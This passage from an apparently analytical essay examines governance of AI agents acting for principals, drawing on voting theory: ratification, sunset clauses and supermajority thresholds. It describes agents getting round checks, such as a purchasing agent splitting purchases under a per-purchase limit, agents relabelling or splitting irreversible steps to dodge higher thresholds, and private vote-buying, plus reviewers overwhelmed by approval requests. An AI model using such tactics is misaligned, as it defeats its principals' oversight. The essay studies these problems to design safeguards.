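Organisations that deploy AI agents can have a similar problem with their existing written rules. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines a compositional policy violation as a workflow in which every step satisfies its own policy, but the whole breaks the policy for the workflow. This happens even though every component works correctly.

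In their simplest example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on any one purchase without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the limit for a single purchase, but together they come to $270. No check in the system tracks the daily total.

A violation can occur even when the system checks the total. In one example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account correctly passes the check and goes forward for an automatic quote. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000. But the check has already run, so the insurer issues the quote without a manager's review.

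To enforce the daily limit, a check needs the running total. A check that uses only the item and price of the current purchase must give the same answer for the first $90 purchase of the day as for the third. The policy permits the first and forbids the third, so even a flawless check of this kind gets one of them wrong. Lowering the limit on each purchase would not solve the problem either, because 251 purchases of $1 also break the daily limit.

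Kurady and colleagues support their argument with constructed examples rather than experiments. Three of the four authors list addresses at a company, runctrl.ai. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, make the same argument with two other hypothetical cases, neither involving an attacker. In one, a network-scheduling agent repeatedly lowers the priority of public-safety traffic. Each change passes its local check, but the network misses its required recovery time. In the other, a clinical agent speeds up several hospital discharges that are each justified but together violate a rule on observation time.

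Software can catch the purchasing violation because the company has written down the $250 limit. The warehouse firms have no such rule, and only they can judge what the accumulated result is worth to them, so they need a vote as well as an automated check.

### Could the check simply run last?

Kurady and colleagues agree that moving the check to the end works for a single quantity, such as the insurance losses. But they argue that a check that adds up losses from earlier steps and applies the referral rule to the total is the whole-workflow check they recommend, rather than a single-step check. They also argue that an insurer may need to check losses, premiums and exposure, which become final at different steps, so no single position in the workflow is late enough to cover them all.

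The argument about several quantities is not fully convincing, because an insurer could check all of them just before committing to the policy. Kurady and colleagues themselves recommend rechecking the total at that point. Running the check last is therefore reasonable for workflows that commit only once, provided it uses the complete record.

Voting on the accumulated result works less well when steps take effect along the way. A check at the end of the day would reveal the $270 only after the agent had spent it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes checking each action before it happens, taking into account everything the agent has done so far and the state of the organisation. This check would block the third purchase because the agent has already spent $180.

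Similarly, before adopting each motion, the firms could compare the accumulated result, including that motion, with the original arrangement. Motion 1 would pass, and every later motion would fail because adding it would leave most firms no better off than at the start. This avoids any cost of undoing motions but leaves firms 4 and 5 at −4.

### Confirmation stages

Some voting procedures add a confirmation stage after the vote. Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, design one for a choice between two options. Everyone votes, and then a randomly chosen bare majority of the voters say in turn whether they approve of the winner. The winner is confirmed as soon as one of them approves. If they all disapprove, a lottery decides, with each option's chance equal to its share of the original votes.

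The lottery is meant to encourage honest voting. Suppose the five firms vote after motion 2, when firms 1, 4 and 5 want to reject the result and firms 2 and 3 want to keep it. If all five vote to keep it, no firm can change the outcome by switching alone, so even the three that dislike the result have no incentive to switch. With a confirmation stage, there is a one-in-ten chance that the three firms drawn are 1, 4 and 5, who would all disapprove. If one of them had voted to reject, the lottery would then give rejection a one-in-five chance. That firm's honest vote therefore raises the chance of rejection by 2 percentage points.

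If the firms vote honestly, rejection wins, and no lottery takes place. Only two firms oppose rejection, so at least one of the three drawn must approve it. The confirmation stage takes at most three steps, whereas having the firms vote one after another takes three to five.

Kirneva and Nuñez extend the procedure to supermajorities, to voters who do not know one another's preferences, and to voters who may abstain. Allowing abstention could be useful for ratification, because busy principals may not vote. Their procedure does not need a minimum turnout rule, which is a common response to abstention but lets a minority block a decision by staying away.

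But the incentive to vote honestly is small and shrinks quickly as the group grows. In a group of 11 where six dislike the result but all have voted to keep it, one honest vote would raise the chance of rejection by only about one in 5,000. Kirneva and Nuñez also note a widespread belief that voters rarely get stuck in this way in practice.

All five warehouse motions would still pass if each had a confirmation stage. Three firms favour each motion, so any three firms drawn would include at least one supporter. The procedure helps a majority get whichever of two options it prefers, but the group still has to choose the right two.

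### Effort, delay and the wording of the question

One vote at the end takes less of the principals' time than voting on every motion, but gives them more to understand at once. Lotfi and Karim point out that a single agent may make thousands of calls to software tools while a person reviews only a handful of decisions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a company's agents can generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing a mass of information under time pressure may approve requests without properly examining them. Approval rates for agents' proposals give some idea of this risk.

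Waiting for ratification also has a drawback, because it can discourage early investment. Suppose a firm must spend 1 point on new shelving to earn the 2 points that a motion offers. If it thinks the principals are equally likely to keep or reject the motion, investing before the vote has an expected value of zero, so the firm has no incentive to start early.

Rejecting the whole result can also discard good decisions. If the agents pass a sixth motion worth 1 point to every firm, the accumulated result becomes −1 for each firm, and all five reject it, losing the sixth motion. Voting on the six motions separately would save the sixth, but the first five would pass again by three votes to two. Horan notes that some legislatures let members vote on whether to divide a question into parts. A group that relies on ratification would have to restrict that option or hold a separate final vote on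 any smaller package against the baseline.

Whoever prepares the question can influence the answer even if every statement in it is true. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurance application contains five facts that together call for a specialist's review. Several agents summarise the file in turn, each accurately, but only one of the five facts reaches the underwriter who makes the final decision. One intermediate summary reports a past loss of $180,000 but leaves out that it is still under investigation. The underwriter reads the file carefully and approves the application. Language-model voters similarly depend on what their ballots show, and experimenters have begun to test how they respond to it.

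Principals can protect themselves by keeping the original records and calculating the result from those rather than from the agents' summaries. This takes little work for a spending total, but much more for a matter of judgement. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that remaking the insurance decision from the original file would take nearly as much work as making it without automation.

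## Theory: decisions that expire unless renewed

Ratification protects principals only if they hold the vote, whereas a sunset clause works even when nobody acts. It does this by changing the fallback, which is what applies if the group makes no new decision. Normally, whatever the group decides this month becomes the fallback at next month's vote. Under a sunset clause, the fallback is instead an arrangement that the group knows in advance, usually the one without the measure. Voters who look ahead will take this into account when they vote this month.

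### Why voters refuse changes they want

Suppose two firms, A and B, share a building, and both must agree to any change. There have been some break-ins nearby, so a night patrol this month would be worth 1 point to A and 4 to B. Both expect the area to be quiet next month, when a patrol would leave A 3 points worse off and B 2 points better off.

If the patrol continues until both firms agree to cancel it, B will refuse to cancel it next month. A expects 1 − 3 = −2 points from agreeing now, so it votes against a patrol that both firms currently want. If the patrol expires after a month, A can safely agree. A then gains 1 point and B gains 4, instead of both getting 0 without the expiry date.

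Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse this problem for two players who keep choosing between the same two options, L and R, as circumstances change. The option in force stays until both players vote to replace it. Suppose a player gains *θ* this period under R and loses *θ* under L. *V*(R) and *V*(L) are what the player expects from all later periods if R or L is the next status quo, and *δ* is its discount factor. The player votes for R if

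*θ* + *δV*(R) > −*θ* + *δV*(L),

which is the same as saying that *θ* is above a cutoff of ½*δ*(*V*(L) − *V*(R)).

A player who did not care about the next status quo would have a cutoff of zero and vote for whatever it preferred now. In the patrol example, R is the patrol. The patrol is worth 1 point to A this month, so *θ* is 0.5. Having no patrol as next month's status quo is worth 3 points to A, so A's cutoff is 1.5 without discounting. A votes no because 0.5 is below 1.5.

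The next status quo matters only if the players later disagree, because they can replace it whenever they agree. A player therefore defends the option it tends to prefer during disagreements. Both players may prefer R on average, but the one who prefers L whenever they disagree will still defend L.

Each side's caution increases the other's. If B expects A to refuse patrols even after break-ins, B should keep an existing patrol even when neither firm needs it, because B would not get it back. A then has even more reason to refuse one. In a numerical example from a working paper with the same title (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011), players prefer different options 34% of the time but vote for different options more than twice as often. The 2016 article shows that, under certain conditions, players may never agree, and that this can happen even with almost identical preferences if the players are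 patient enough.

### Sunsets and simple majority

The working papers argue for sunset clauses. If every decision lapses automatically and the fallback never depends on earlier votes, a vote cannot affect later bargaining. Both cutoffs fall to zero, and the players vote for what they currently prefer. Dziuda and Loeper (2010) conclude that an automatic sunset improves total welfare "under mild regularity conditions".

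The 2011 version assumes that one player always values R at least as much as the other does. Under that assumption, some predetermined fallback always gives the players at least as much in total as an endogenous status quo, but it may have to vary with circumstances, such as booms and recessions. A single fallback for all circumstances can do worse, although the difference was small in the paper's example. One player may also lose even when the total rises. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that disputes over which fallback to adopt could cause deadlock. They also note that automatic sunsets are rare outside laws such as those that end state agencies in 24 US states.

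They favour simple majority for a related reason. Suppose the group can rank its voters by how much they value R. Under simple majority, the middle voter decides every vote. She can reverse a change whenever she likes, so she has no reason to resist one she wants now. If a change needs more than a simple majority, two voters on opposite sides of the middle have to agree, and each again has a reason to defend the status quo she favours.

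Requiring more votes to adopt an option than to leave it can have the opposite of its intended effect and keep that option in force more often. In one example with three voters, option L is in force 69% of the time under simple majority. Requiring unanimity to adopt L, but only a majority to leave it, would reduce this to 55% if everyone voted honestly. But voters who look ahead know how hard it would be to return to L, so they refuse to leave it, and L is in force more than 99.9% of the time.

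This argument does not apply to the five warehouse firms, so any benefit they get from sunsets must have another cause. Nobody can rank the firms on one line, because a different set of three gains from each motion. Their agents also approve too much, whereas the argument is about approving too little.

### What happens if everything expires

Expiry creates a new difficulty when voters choose an amount rather than one of two options. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studies two parties that set spending on a public service in each of two periods. A randomly chosen party makes each proposal, which takes effect only if the other party accepts it. Spending can be discretionary, which expires after one period and leaves a fallback of zero, or mandatory, which continues until the parties change it.

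In one of their examples, scaled up here by 100, party A wants to spend 40 in the first year and 20 in the second, while party B wants 60 and then 80. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount it wants. Suppose that nothing is in force at the start, A proposes first, and each party has an even chance of proposing in the second year. The outcomes are:

| Rule | First year | Second year | A's expected loss | B's expected loss |
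|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spending expires | 40 | 20 if A proposes, 40 if B does | 200 | 3,000 |
| All spending lasts | 30 | 30 | 200 | 3,400 |
| Parties can combine both kinds | 40 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 |

If all spending expires, second-year spending depends on who proposes it. B cannot get 80, but it can get A to accept 40, because A considers 40 no worse than the fallback of zero. If all spending lasts, A knows its first-year proposal will become the second year's fallback, so it proposes 30, which is less than either party wants in the first year. Both parties would prefer spending 40 in the first year and 30 in the second to either of these outcomes. Under that plan, A would lose 100 and B would lose 2,900.

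Combining the two kinds of spending lets A propose a lasting programme of 20 and a further 20 for the first year only. In the second year, A will reject any increase and B will reject any cut, so it no longer matters who proposes. This outcome is Pareto optimal, but B does worse than under either of the simpler rules because A, as the first proposer, effectively sets spending for both years.

Bowen and colleagues prove that if the parties want to spend different amounts in both periods, letting all spending expire is efficient within each period but inefficient over time. Making all spending last is usually inefficient when the parties' wishes change. Combining expiring and lasting spending is efficient if both parties want to spend less over time and a technical condition on their preferences holds. If the parties can also make temporary cuts to lasting programmes, the combination is efficient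 for any change in their wishes that they can predict.

Over more than two periods, the parties need several expiry dates. To spend 50, 40 and then 30, they could make 30 permanent, let 10 expire after two years and let another 10 expire after one. If future circumstances are uncertain, they can adopt a rule that adjusts automatically, such as one that extends unemployment benefits when unemployment rises. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) likewise prefers self-adjusting laws to sunset dates in areas such as fiscal policy, where lawmakers can find suitable indicators. She acknowledges that such laws often take considerable effort to design because lawmakers need information in advance. Bowen and colleagues add that some influences, such as the mood of the electorate, may be impossible to write into a rule.

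Their results suggest that expiry is most useful when preferences change but the same party always proposes. Expiring programmes can then be efficient, while lasting ones generally are not. If preferences are stable but the proposer changes, lasting programmes work well and expiring ones do not. Dziuda and Loeper judge expiry more favourably partly because their model has no proposer, so expiry cannot give anyone the power to choose an amount.

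### Expiry one by one and as a block

Suppose each warehouse motion now produces its gains and losses every month it is in force, instead of once. With all five in force, every firm loses 2 points a month.

Giving each motion its own expiry date makes no difference. When motion 1 comes up for renewal, firms 1, 2 and 3 each gain 2 points a month by keeping it, so it passes again by three votes to two. The other four motions are renewed in the same way, and the firms continue to lose 2 points a month.

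If all five motions expire as a block, the firms can either renew them all, in which case each firm loses 2 points a month, or let them all lapse, in which case each gets 0. All five firms choose to let them lapse. As with ratification, the firms have only two options, but here they compare future months rather than the total so far, and a missed vote ends the motions instead of leaving them in force.

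The agents could still pass the motions again one at a time. Suppose they pass one at the start of each month, in the original order, and the block expires after five months. The running totals from the original warehouse example are now the firms' monthly results, which add up as follows:

| Over the next five months | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Firm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms renew the block | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
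| The block lapses and the agents start again | −12 | 0 | +12 | −6 | −24 |

Firms that foresee this no longer agree on whether to renew the block. Firms 1 and 5 would renew it, but the other three outvote them. Letting it lapse reduces the average loss from 10 points to 6 but spreads the losses very unevenly. The firms could prevent this by allowing agents to revive a lapsed motion only as part of a package that the principals approve. That would keep all five firms at zero, but it would delay the return of any motion that later became useful.

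The result also depends on what else is in the block. If it includes a sixth measure worth 5 points a month to every firm, the whole block is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points to each, and all five firms vote to renew it, including the harmful measures. If the sixth measure were in a separate block, the firms would renew it and let the others expire, so whoever sorts decisions into blocks can influence which of them survive.

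### Favours, accidental lapses and investment

Renewal gives agents a chance to bargain for favours. Suppose the sixth measure is the only one in force and is about to expire, and agent 1 drafts the renewal. Agent 1 could add motion 1 to the proposal. Firms 1, 2 and 3 would then each get 7 points a month, while firms 4 and 5 would each get 1 point instead of 5. Firms 4 and 5 would still vote yes if the alternative was losing the measure altogether. Romer and Rosenthal's school officials had the same advantage when the fallback budget was very low.

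Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that whether lawmakers renew a temporary law depends on how acceptable they find the permanent law that would apply if it expired, not on the temporary law itself. A group that wants to limit bargaining at renewal could therefore choose a moderate fallback, such as a reduced version of the measure, instead of ending it completely.

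Useful decisions may also lapse because voters run out of time, fail to agree on terms or miss a notice. If the chance of this is 2% at each renewal, the risk over a year is 2% for a measure with a one-year term and about 22% for one that needs renewing every month. The harm can start before the deadline. Kysar points out that people's expectation that Congress will fail to reach a deal has itself done harm.

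Short terms also discourage investment, just as waiting for ratification does. Suppose a firm can spend 12 points on shelving that earns 2 points in each month that a motion stays in force, for up to a year. If the motion is certain to last the year, the firm earns 24 points and should buy the shelving. If the motion comes up for renewal each month with an 80% chance of passing, expected earnings fall to about 9 points, and the firm should not buy it. Legal scholars disagree about whether the benefits of temporary laws outweigh such drawbacks. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws.

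### Choosing a term

A sensible term depends mainly on how quickly good decisions become harmful, how much harm they then do, and how much time each renewal takes. Suppose a package turns harmful about once every 36 months, and each firm then loses 4 points a month until the package expires. If a term lasts *n* months, the harm lasts *n*/2 months on average, so each firm can expect to lose about 4 × (*n*/2) ÷ 36 = *n*/18 points a month. If each renewal takes 2 points' worth of every firm's time, reviews use another 2/*n* points a month. The total loss is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives a term of 6 months.

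The best term doubles to 12 months if reviews cost four times as much, and halves to 3 months if the harm is four times as great. The calculation leaves out investment and accidental lapses, both of which favour longer terms. It also assumes that voters will recognise and reject a harmful package, so it applies when the warehouse motions expire as a block, not one by one.

A group could give different decisions different terms, such as a long one for a decision that requires expensive equipment and a short one for a trial whose effects will soon be clear. AI agents could easily renew decisions every hour, much as some software permissions already expire after a set time, but if the principals have to take part, their available time limits how short the term can be.

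## Theory: higher vote thresholds for steps that cannot be undone

A sunset clause helps only if the effects of a decision end when the decision does. If the warehouse firms vote to demolish a loading dock, the dock will not come back when the motion expires. They could protect themselves by making such a motion harder to pass, for example by requiring four votes out of five. They would then have to decide how high to set the threshold and which decisions it covers.

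### The pit of losses

*The Optimal Majority Threshold as a Function of the Variation Coefficient* (Chebotarev, Malyshev and colleagues, 2018) uses the Voting in Stochastic Environment (ViSE) model, in which a group of agents votes on a long series of proposals. Each proposal would give each agent a gain or a loss, drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Agents vote yes only if they would gain. If enough agents vote yes, everyone receives their gain or loss. Otherwise, nothing changes.

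Suppose 21 agents vote by simple majority, and each agent loses 5 points on average from a proposal, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Agents who benefit from a proposal gain 6.4 points on average, and those who are harmed lose 10.1. Only about 3% of proposals pass, and two thirds of those pass with the minimum of 11 votes. When a proposal passes with 11 votes, the winners gain about 71 points in total and the ten losers lose about 101. After a thousand proposals, each agent can expect to have lost about 35 points, even though a majority approved every change.

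Chebotarev and colleagues call this the "pit of losses". For 21 agents, it appears when the average proposal is between roughly 0.27 and 0.9 standard deviations below zero. If proposals are worse than that, hardly any pass, so the agents lose very little. The pit is deepest for a group of seven and becomes shallower as the group grows, which suggests that small committees are most at risk. Chebotarev and colleagues credit A. V. Malishevsky with first demonstrating, in 1969, that a series of self-interested votes can be extremely bad for all the voters.

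### A formula for the threshold

Let *G* be the average gain of the agents who gain from a proposal, and *L* the average loss of those who lose. If *k* agents out of *n* gain, the expected change in the group's total is

*kG* − (*n* − *k*)*L*.

This is positive when *k*/*n* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). The best threshold is therefore *L*/(*G* + *L*), because every proposal with enough supporters to raise the expected total then passes and all others fail. Since every agent faces the same distribution of gains and losses, this threshold also gives each agent the highest expected gain.

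Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, proves this result for any distribution that has an average. Chebotarev and colleagues had earlier derived a formula for the normal distribution:

*F*(*ρ*) × (1 − *ρF*(−*ρ*)/*f*(*ρ*)).

Here *ρ* is the average proposal divided by the standard deviation, *F* is the standard normal distribution function, and *f* is its density. In the example, *ρ* is −0.5, and the formula gives 0.309 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.691/0.352) = 0.61. The simpler rule gives the same answer, 10.1/(6.4 + 10.1) = 0.61.

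The table applies the rule to 21 agents when the standard deviation is 10 points.

| Average proposal, per agent | *G* | *L* | Best threshold | Votes needed out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 39% | 9 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 11 |
| −5 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 61% | 13 |
| −10 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 71% | 15 |

A high threshold sacrifices a lot of value when most proposals are good. If the average proposal is worth +5 points, a rule requiring 15 votes would reject about half of all proposals, and nearly all of the rejected ones would have raised the expected total.

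Malyshev found that the best threshold can fall as proposals get worse. This happens with some distributions that produce occasional extreme gains and losses, when the average value of a proposal drops slightly below zero. The best threshold depends on how large the typical loss is compared with the typical gain, and this ratio does not always move with the average.

### Four votes out of five in the warehouse

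For the five warehouse motions, *G* is 2 and *L* is 4. The best threshold is 4/6, so more than two thirds of the firms should have to agree. Three votes out of five is 60%, so a motion would need four. No motion has more than three supporters, so all five fail and every firm stays at zero.

But the four-of-five rule also blocks a motion that gives 3 points to each of three firms and takes 1 point from each of the other two, even though it adds 9 − 2 = 7 points in total. For such motions, *L*/(*G* + *L*) is only 1/4, so two votes out of five should be enough.

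If the agents cannot tell these two kinds of motion apart in advance, or cannot agree which is which, they have to use the same threshold for both. The group loses 2 points when it passes a harmful motion and 7 when it blocks a useful one, so the four-of-five rule is better than simple majority only if more than seven ninths of the motions are harmful. A group would need a record of past decisions to estimate this share.

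The formula also assumes that the firms take turns winning and losing. If the same two firms lose every time, a threshold that maximises the total can still leave them steadily worse off.

Agents could instead keep simple majority and vote more cautiously. *On Optimal Group Claims at Voting in a Stochastic Environment* (Malyshev and Chebotarev, 2017) considers 100 agents, half of whom form a bloc that supports a proposal only if its members' average gain exceeds a set minimum. When each agent loses 1 point per proposal on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a minimum of zero makes the bloc richer and the agents as a whole poorer. A minimum slightly above 0.2 points is enough to stop the agents as a whole from losing, and a minimum of 1 point is best for them. But the bloc itself earns the most with a minimum of zero, so it has no selfish reason to be more careful, whereas a higher vote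 threshold does not depend on the bloc's restraint.

### Thresholds that prevent cycles

Supermajorities can also stop a group from cycling through the same options. A rule requiring more than two thirds prevents the classic Condorcet cycle, in which every majority is two to one. However, the same pattern with *N* options produces majorities of 1 − 1/*N* (MacIver, 2017), so no threshold short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options. For example, five voters can rank five options so that each loses to another by four votes to one, and a four-of-five rule would not stop them from cycling.

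Lower thresholds are enough if voters' preferences have some structure. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, considers choices that can vary continuously, such as how much to spend on each of several services. He assumes that each voter likes any mixture of two options at least as much as the one they like less. If the group is choosing *d* amounts, a threshold above *d*/(*d* + 1) guarantees that at least one option cannot lose to any other. The threshold is therefore more than one half for one amount, more than two thirds for two, and more than five sixths for five, which would require all five warehouse firms to agree.

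*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64% threshold is enough, however many amounts the group is choosing, if voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. The result requires one condition on individual preferences and another on how preferences are spread across the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) extend the result and show that the average voter's favourite outcome cannot be beaten under a 64% rule.

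The number comes from geometry. If each voter's favourite outcome is a point on a map, and voters prefer whichever option is closer to their point, then a rival to the outcome at the average point wins only the voters on one side of a line. When the points are spread evenly over a triangle, no line through the average point leaves more than 5/9 of them on one side. The limit rises in more dimensions but never exceeds about 63.2%. The argument fails if voters cluster into opposing groups.

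The five firms do not meet these conditions, since they are choosing among yes-or-no motions and have sharply opposed interests. A four-of-five rule happens to prevent cycles anyway. No combination of motions leaves more than three firms better off than at the start, so none can win the four votes needed to replace the original arrangement. But if motion 1 is already in force when the firms adopt the rule, no other combination can win four votes against that either. The rule therefore protects whatever arrangement is in force when the firms adopt it, which may not be a good one.

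### Why irreversible steps might need more votes

The formula *L*/(*G* + *L*) does not by itself justify a special threshold for irreversible steps. If a motion gives each winner 2 points a month and takes 4 from each loser, making it permanent multiplies both amounts by the same number of months, so the best threshold is still two thirds. Permanence matters mainly when the group's preferences may change or its members may learn something later.

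*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019) studies a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step. Its motivating case is the 2016 referendum in which 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union.

Their model can be applied to a large association of firms deciding each year whether to demolish its loading dock. Keeping the dock is worth 5 points a year to every firm. Without the dock, a firm gets 10 points in years when the extra space suits it and 0 in other years. The share of firms that would rather have the space varies randomly from year to year, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.

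If the association could rebuild the dock for free, it should remove the dock whenever more than half the firms want the space. When 60% want the space, removal raises the average firm's result by 1 point that year. But if demolition is permanent, the association also gives up the chance to use the dock in later years when most firms need it. If it keeps the dock, it can still demolish it later. If the firms value next year's results half as much as this year's, the association should demolish the dock only when at least 59% are in favour. If they value next year's results 0.9 times as much, the threshold rises to 76%.

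Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do far more damage than setting it too high. Under a low threshold, firms may expect the others to demolish the dock soon, so they vote for demolition as soon as it suits them, even if everyone would gain by keeping the dock permanently. A high threshold makes this expectation harder to sustain. And if demolition is usually the better choice, some firms that need the dock this year will vote to demolish it anyway, because they know another chance may not come for a long time.

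They also consider requiring two majorities in a row. This avoids choosing an exact threshold, but it can delay useful decisions. It would not help the original warehouse firms, because the same three firms would vote for each motion both times.

### The option to wait

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) gives another reason for a supermajority. In its model, a group votes on a permanent project this year and, if it rejects the project, votes again next year. Each voter knows how the project would affect them this year, but not how it would affect them next year.

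Suppose a project costs each firm 8 points a year and brings it either 10 points or nothing, with equal probability each year. A firm that would benefit this year gains 2 points now but expects to lose 3 next year, for an expected total of −1. If a large group voting by simple majority rejects the project this year, it has about a 50% chance of passing it next year, so waiting has an expected value of −1.5. The firm therefore votes for the project, even though it expects to lose from it, because it expects to lose more by waiting.

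Useful projects have the opposite problem, because a firm can vote against one in the hope that it will pass later. If the cost is 2 points a year, a firm that would get nothing this year loses 2 now and expects to gain 3 next year, for a total of +1. Waiting is worth more, at 1.5, because it offers a 50% chance of the same gain of 3 without this year's loss.

Under a two-thirds rule, a large group is unlikely to pass either project next year, so waiting is worth almost nothing. So the firm votes against the expensive project and for the cheap one. A higher threshold can therefore help a good project pass sooner by making people less willing to wait for a better moment.

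If projects' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the possible range, the best single threshold is between 7/11, or about 64%, and two thirds. For a group of five, that means four votes. Without a second chance to vote, a simple majority would be best. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% comes from different assumptions, so the match between the two figures is not extra evidence for that number.

One of Messner and Polborn's results complicates the idea of raising the threshold only for irreversible steps. They find that a supermajority remains best even if the group can probably undo the project in the second year, provided undoing it takes the same supermajority. In a large group, a supermajority rarely forms to undo the project, so the first vote usually decides the outcome for both years. Voters then have to consider the project's lasting costs instead of voting for whatever suits them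 this year.

Moldovanu and Rosar, by contrast, find that simple majority is best when both options are reversible. In their model, only the number of people who prefer each option changes, and a majority vote measures that well. In Messner and Polborn's model, projects also differ in how much they cost compared with what the winners gain, and a supermajority is better at screening out the expensive ones. A group that worries mostly about changing preferences therefore has reason to reserve the high threshold for irreversible steps, while a group that often faces wasteful proposals may want to use it more widely.

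Both arguments weaken if voters already know how a decision will affect them. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold moves closer to simple majority as voters' current preferences better predict their future ones. The warehouse motions have known, fixed effects, so the firms have nothing to learn by waiting. They benefit from a four-of-five rule only because each motion's losses are large relative to its gains.

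### Voters who learn only by trying

Waiting is less useful when a group has to try something to find out whether it works. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) studies a group choosing between a safe arrangement with a known value and a new one that will suit some members and not others. The new arrangement has to be in force for members to discover that it suits them. Those who have not yet benefited gradually lose hope that they will.

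Suppose the safe arrangement is worth 1 point a month, and the new one is worth an average of 3 points a month to the firms it suits and nothing to the rest. A firm deciding alone might keep trying the new arrangement until it thinks its chance of benefiting has fallen to 20%. This assumes that the rate at which it discounts the future equals the rate at which firms suited to the new arrangement receive their first benefit. Once the chance falls below one third, the firm expects to earn less in the short run than it would under the safe arrangement, but it keeps trying until 20% because it may learn that the new one suits it.

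Strulovici finds that groups are less willing to experiment, for two reasons. In a "loser trap", a majority of winners keeps the new arrangement in place against the losers' wishes. In "winner frustration", members who have not benefited end the trial even though it suits others. As the group becomes very large, members stop giving weight to what they might learn. In the example, they would give up at a chance of one third.

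Requiring unanimity for the new arrangement removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse, because one unlucky member can end the trial. In Strulovici's main model, the best rule is a threshold that starts low and rises on a schedule agreed in advance, rather than a fixed one. If the new arrangement is worth keeping, the number of known winners should grow over time, and they can supply the extra votes. However, *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study of a related model, found that simple majority did better than the theoretically optimal rule.

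These results suggest that the firms should require fewer votes to start a trial than to make it permanent. To find out whether they can manage without a loading dock, for example, they could let a simple majority close it for a month but require four votes to demolish it.

### Buying the last vote

A higher threshold gives more bargaining power to those whose votes the group still needs. For example, the motion that gives three firms 3 points each makes the other two lose 1 point each. Under a four-of-five rule, the winners can offer either loser slightly more than 1 point for its vote, and competition between the two losers keeps the offer low. Under unanimity, the winners need both votes. If firm 5 settles for 1 point, firm 4 can hold out for nearly all of the remaining 8. Bargaining also takes time, and experimenters have measured the delay that unanimity causes in human committees.

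Concessions can also be useful, by compensating people who would otherwise lose. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that a voting rule affects which proposals people make as well as whether those proposals pass. If the winners know they need a fourth vote, they may design a motion that harms firm 4 less.

But they may also buy that vote without compensating the fifth firm. Suppose firms 1, 2 and 3 each pay 1.4 points to firm 4 to support motion 1. They each finish at +0.6, firm 4 finishes at +0.2, and firm 5 finishes at −4. The motion passes by four votes to one and still reduces the firms' combined total by 2 points. If the firms make a similar deal on each of the five motions, leaving out a different firm each time, every firm finishes at −2 again.

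Firm 5 could stop the first deal by paying firm 4 to vote no. The winners have only 6 points to offer, which would leave firm 4 at most 2 points ahead, so firm 5 could outbid them with slightly more than 2. Messner and Polborn note that if voters can see one another's gains and losses and can freely make payments, bargaining leads to the same projects under any majority rule. However, firm 5 would have to pay to keep what it already had, and it would have to know about the deal before the vote, which may be difficult if agents negotiate privately and quickly. Unanimity blocks motion 1 more reliably, because the winners' gain of 6 points cannot cover the losers' loss of 8.

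### When doing nothing is also irreversible

A supermajority rule favours the status quo, which may itself be harmful. If three of the five firms want to replace an unsafe loading ramp and two refuse to share the cost, the ramp stays. Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge that a minority can impose the status quo on a majority in this way. Dziuda and Loeper, who argue for simple majority, add that voters defend an existing arrangement more stubbornly when they know it would be hard to bring back.

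The firms can limit this problem by requiring four votes to take a step but only three to reverse it, where reversal is possible. This does not help if doing nothing is also irreversible. Suppose the warehouse lease ends in June and the landlord has another tenant waiting. If renewing the lease takes four votes, two firms can block it and all five lose the building, but if letting it go takes four votes, two firms can keep the others tied to an expensive lease. The rule has to specify what happens if neither side gets four votes, and that choice may matter more than the threshold.

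### Labels and split decisions

If irreversible steps need four votes and all other steps need three, an agent whose proposal has three votes has a reason to call it reversible. Messner and Polborn assume that a group cannot normally set different thresholds for different types of project, because people would disagree about which type a project belonged to. They raise a similar objection to separate thresholds for new and old projects, since a group may have no objective way to tell whether a supposedly new project is an old one presented differently.

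Suppose the firms treat a step as irreversible if undoing it would take more than 10 points. Demolishing the dock would take 16 points to undo, so it needs four votes. An agent could instead make separate proposals to sell the lifting equipment, remove the doors, cut the power supply and build storage over the vehicle bays. Each step would take 4 points to undo, so all four proposals could pass with three votes each, and the firms would still lose the dock. The purchasing agent that made three $90 purchases got around its daily limit in a similar way.

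To prevent this, the firms could add up the cost of undoing every step since a fixed baseline, and require four votes for any step that takes the total above 10 points. The first two proposals would still need only three votes, because the total would be only 8. The third would raise it to 12 and need four. Someone would still have to estimate these costs, and agents running on the same model might all make the same mistake.

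The firms would also need to decide who determines whether a step is reversible. If three votes are enough to declare a step reversible, the same three firms can do so and then pass the motion. If any two firms can declare a step irreversible, they can block every motion they dislike, including the one worth 7 points to the group. An outside assessor chosen in advance would avoid both problems but add cost and delay to every disputed vote.

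## Theory: keeping decisions reversible

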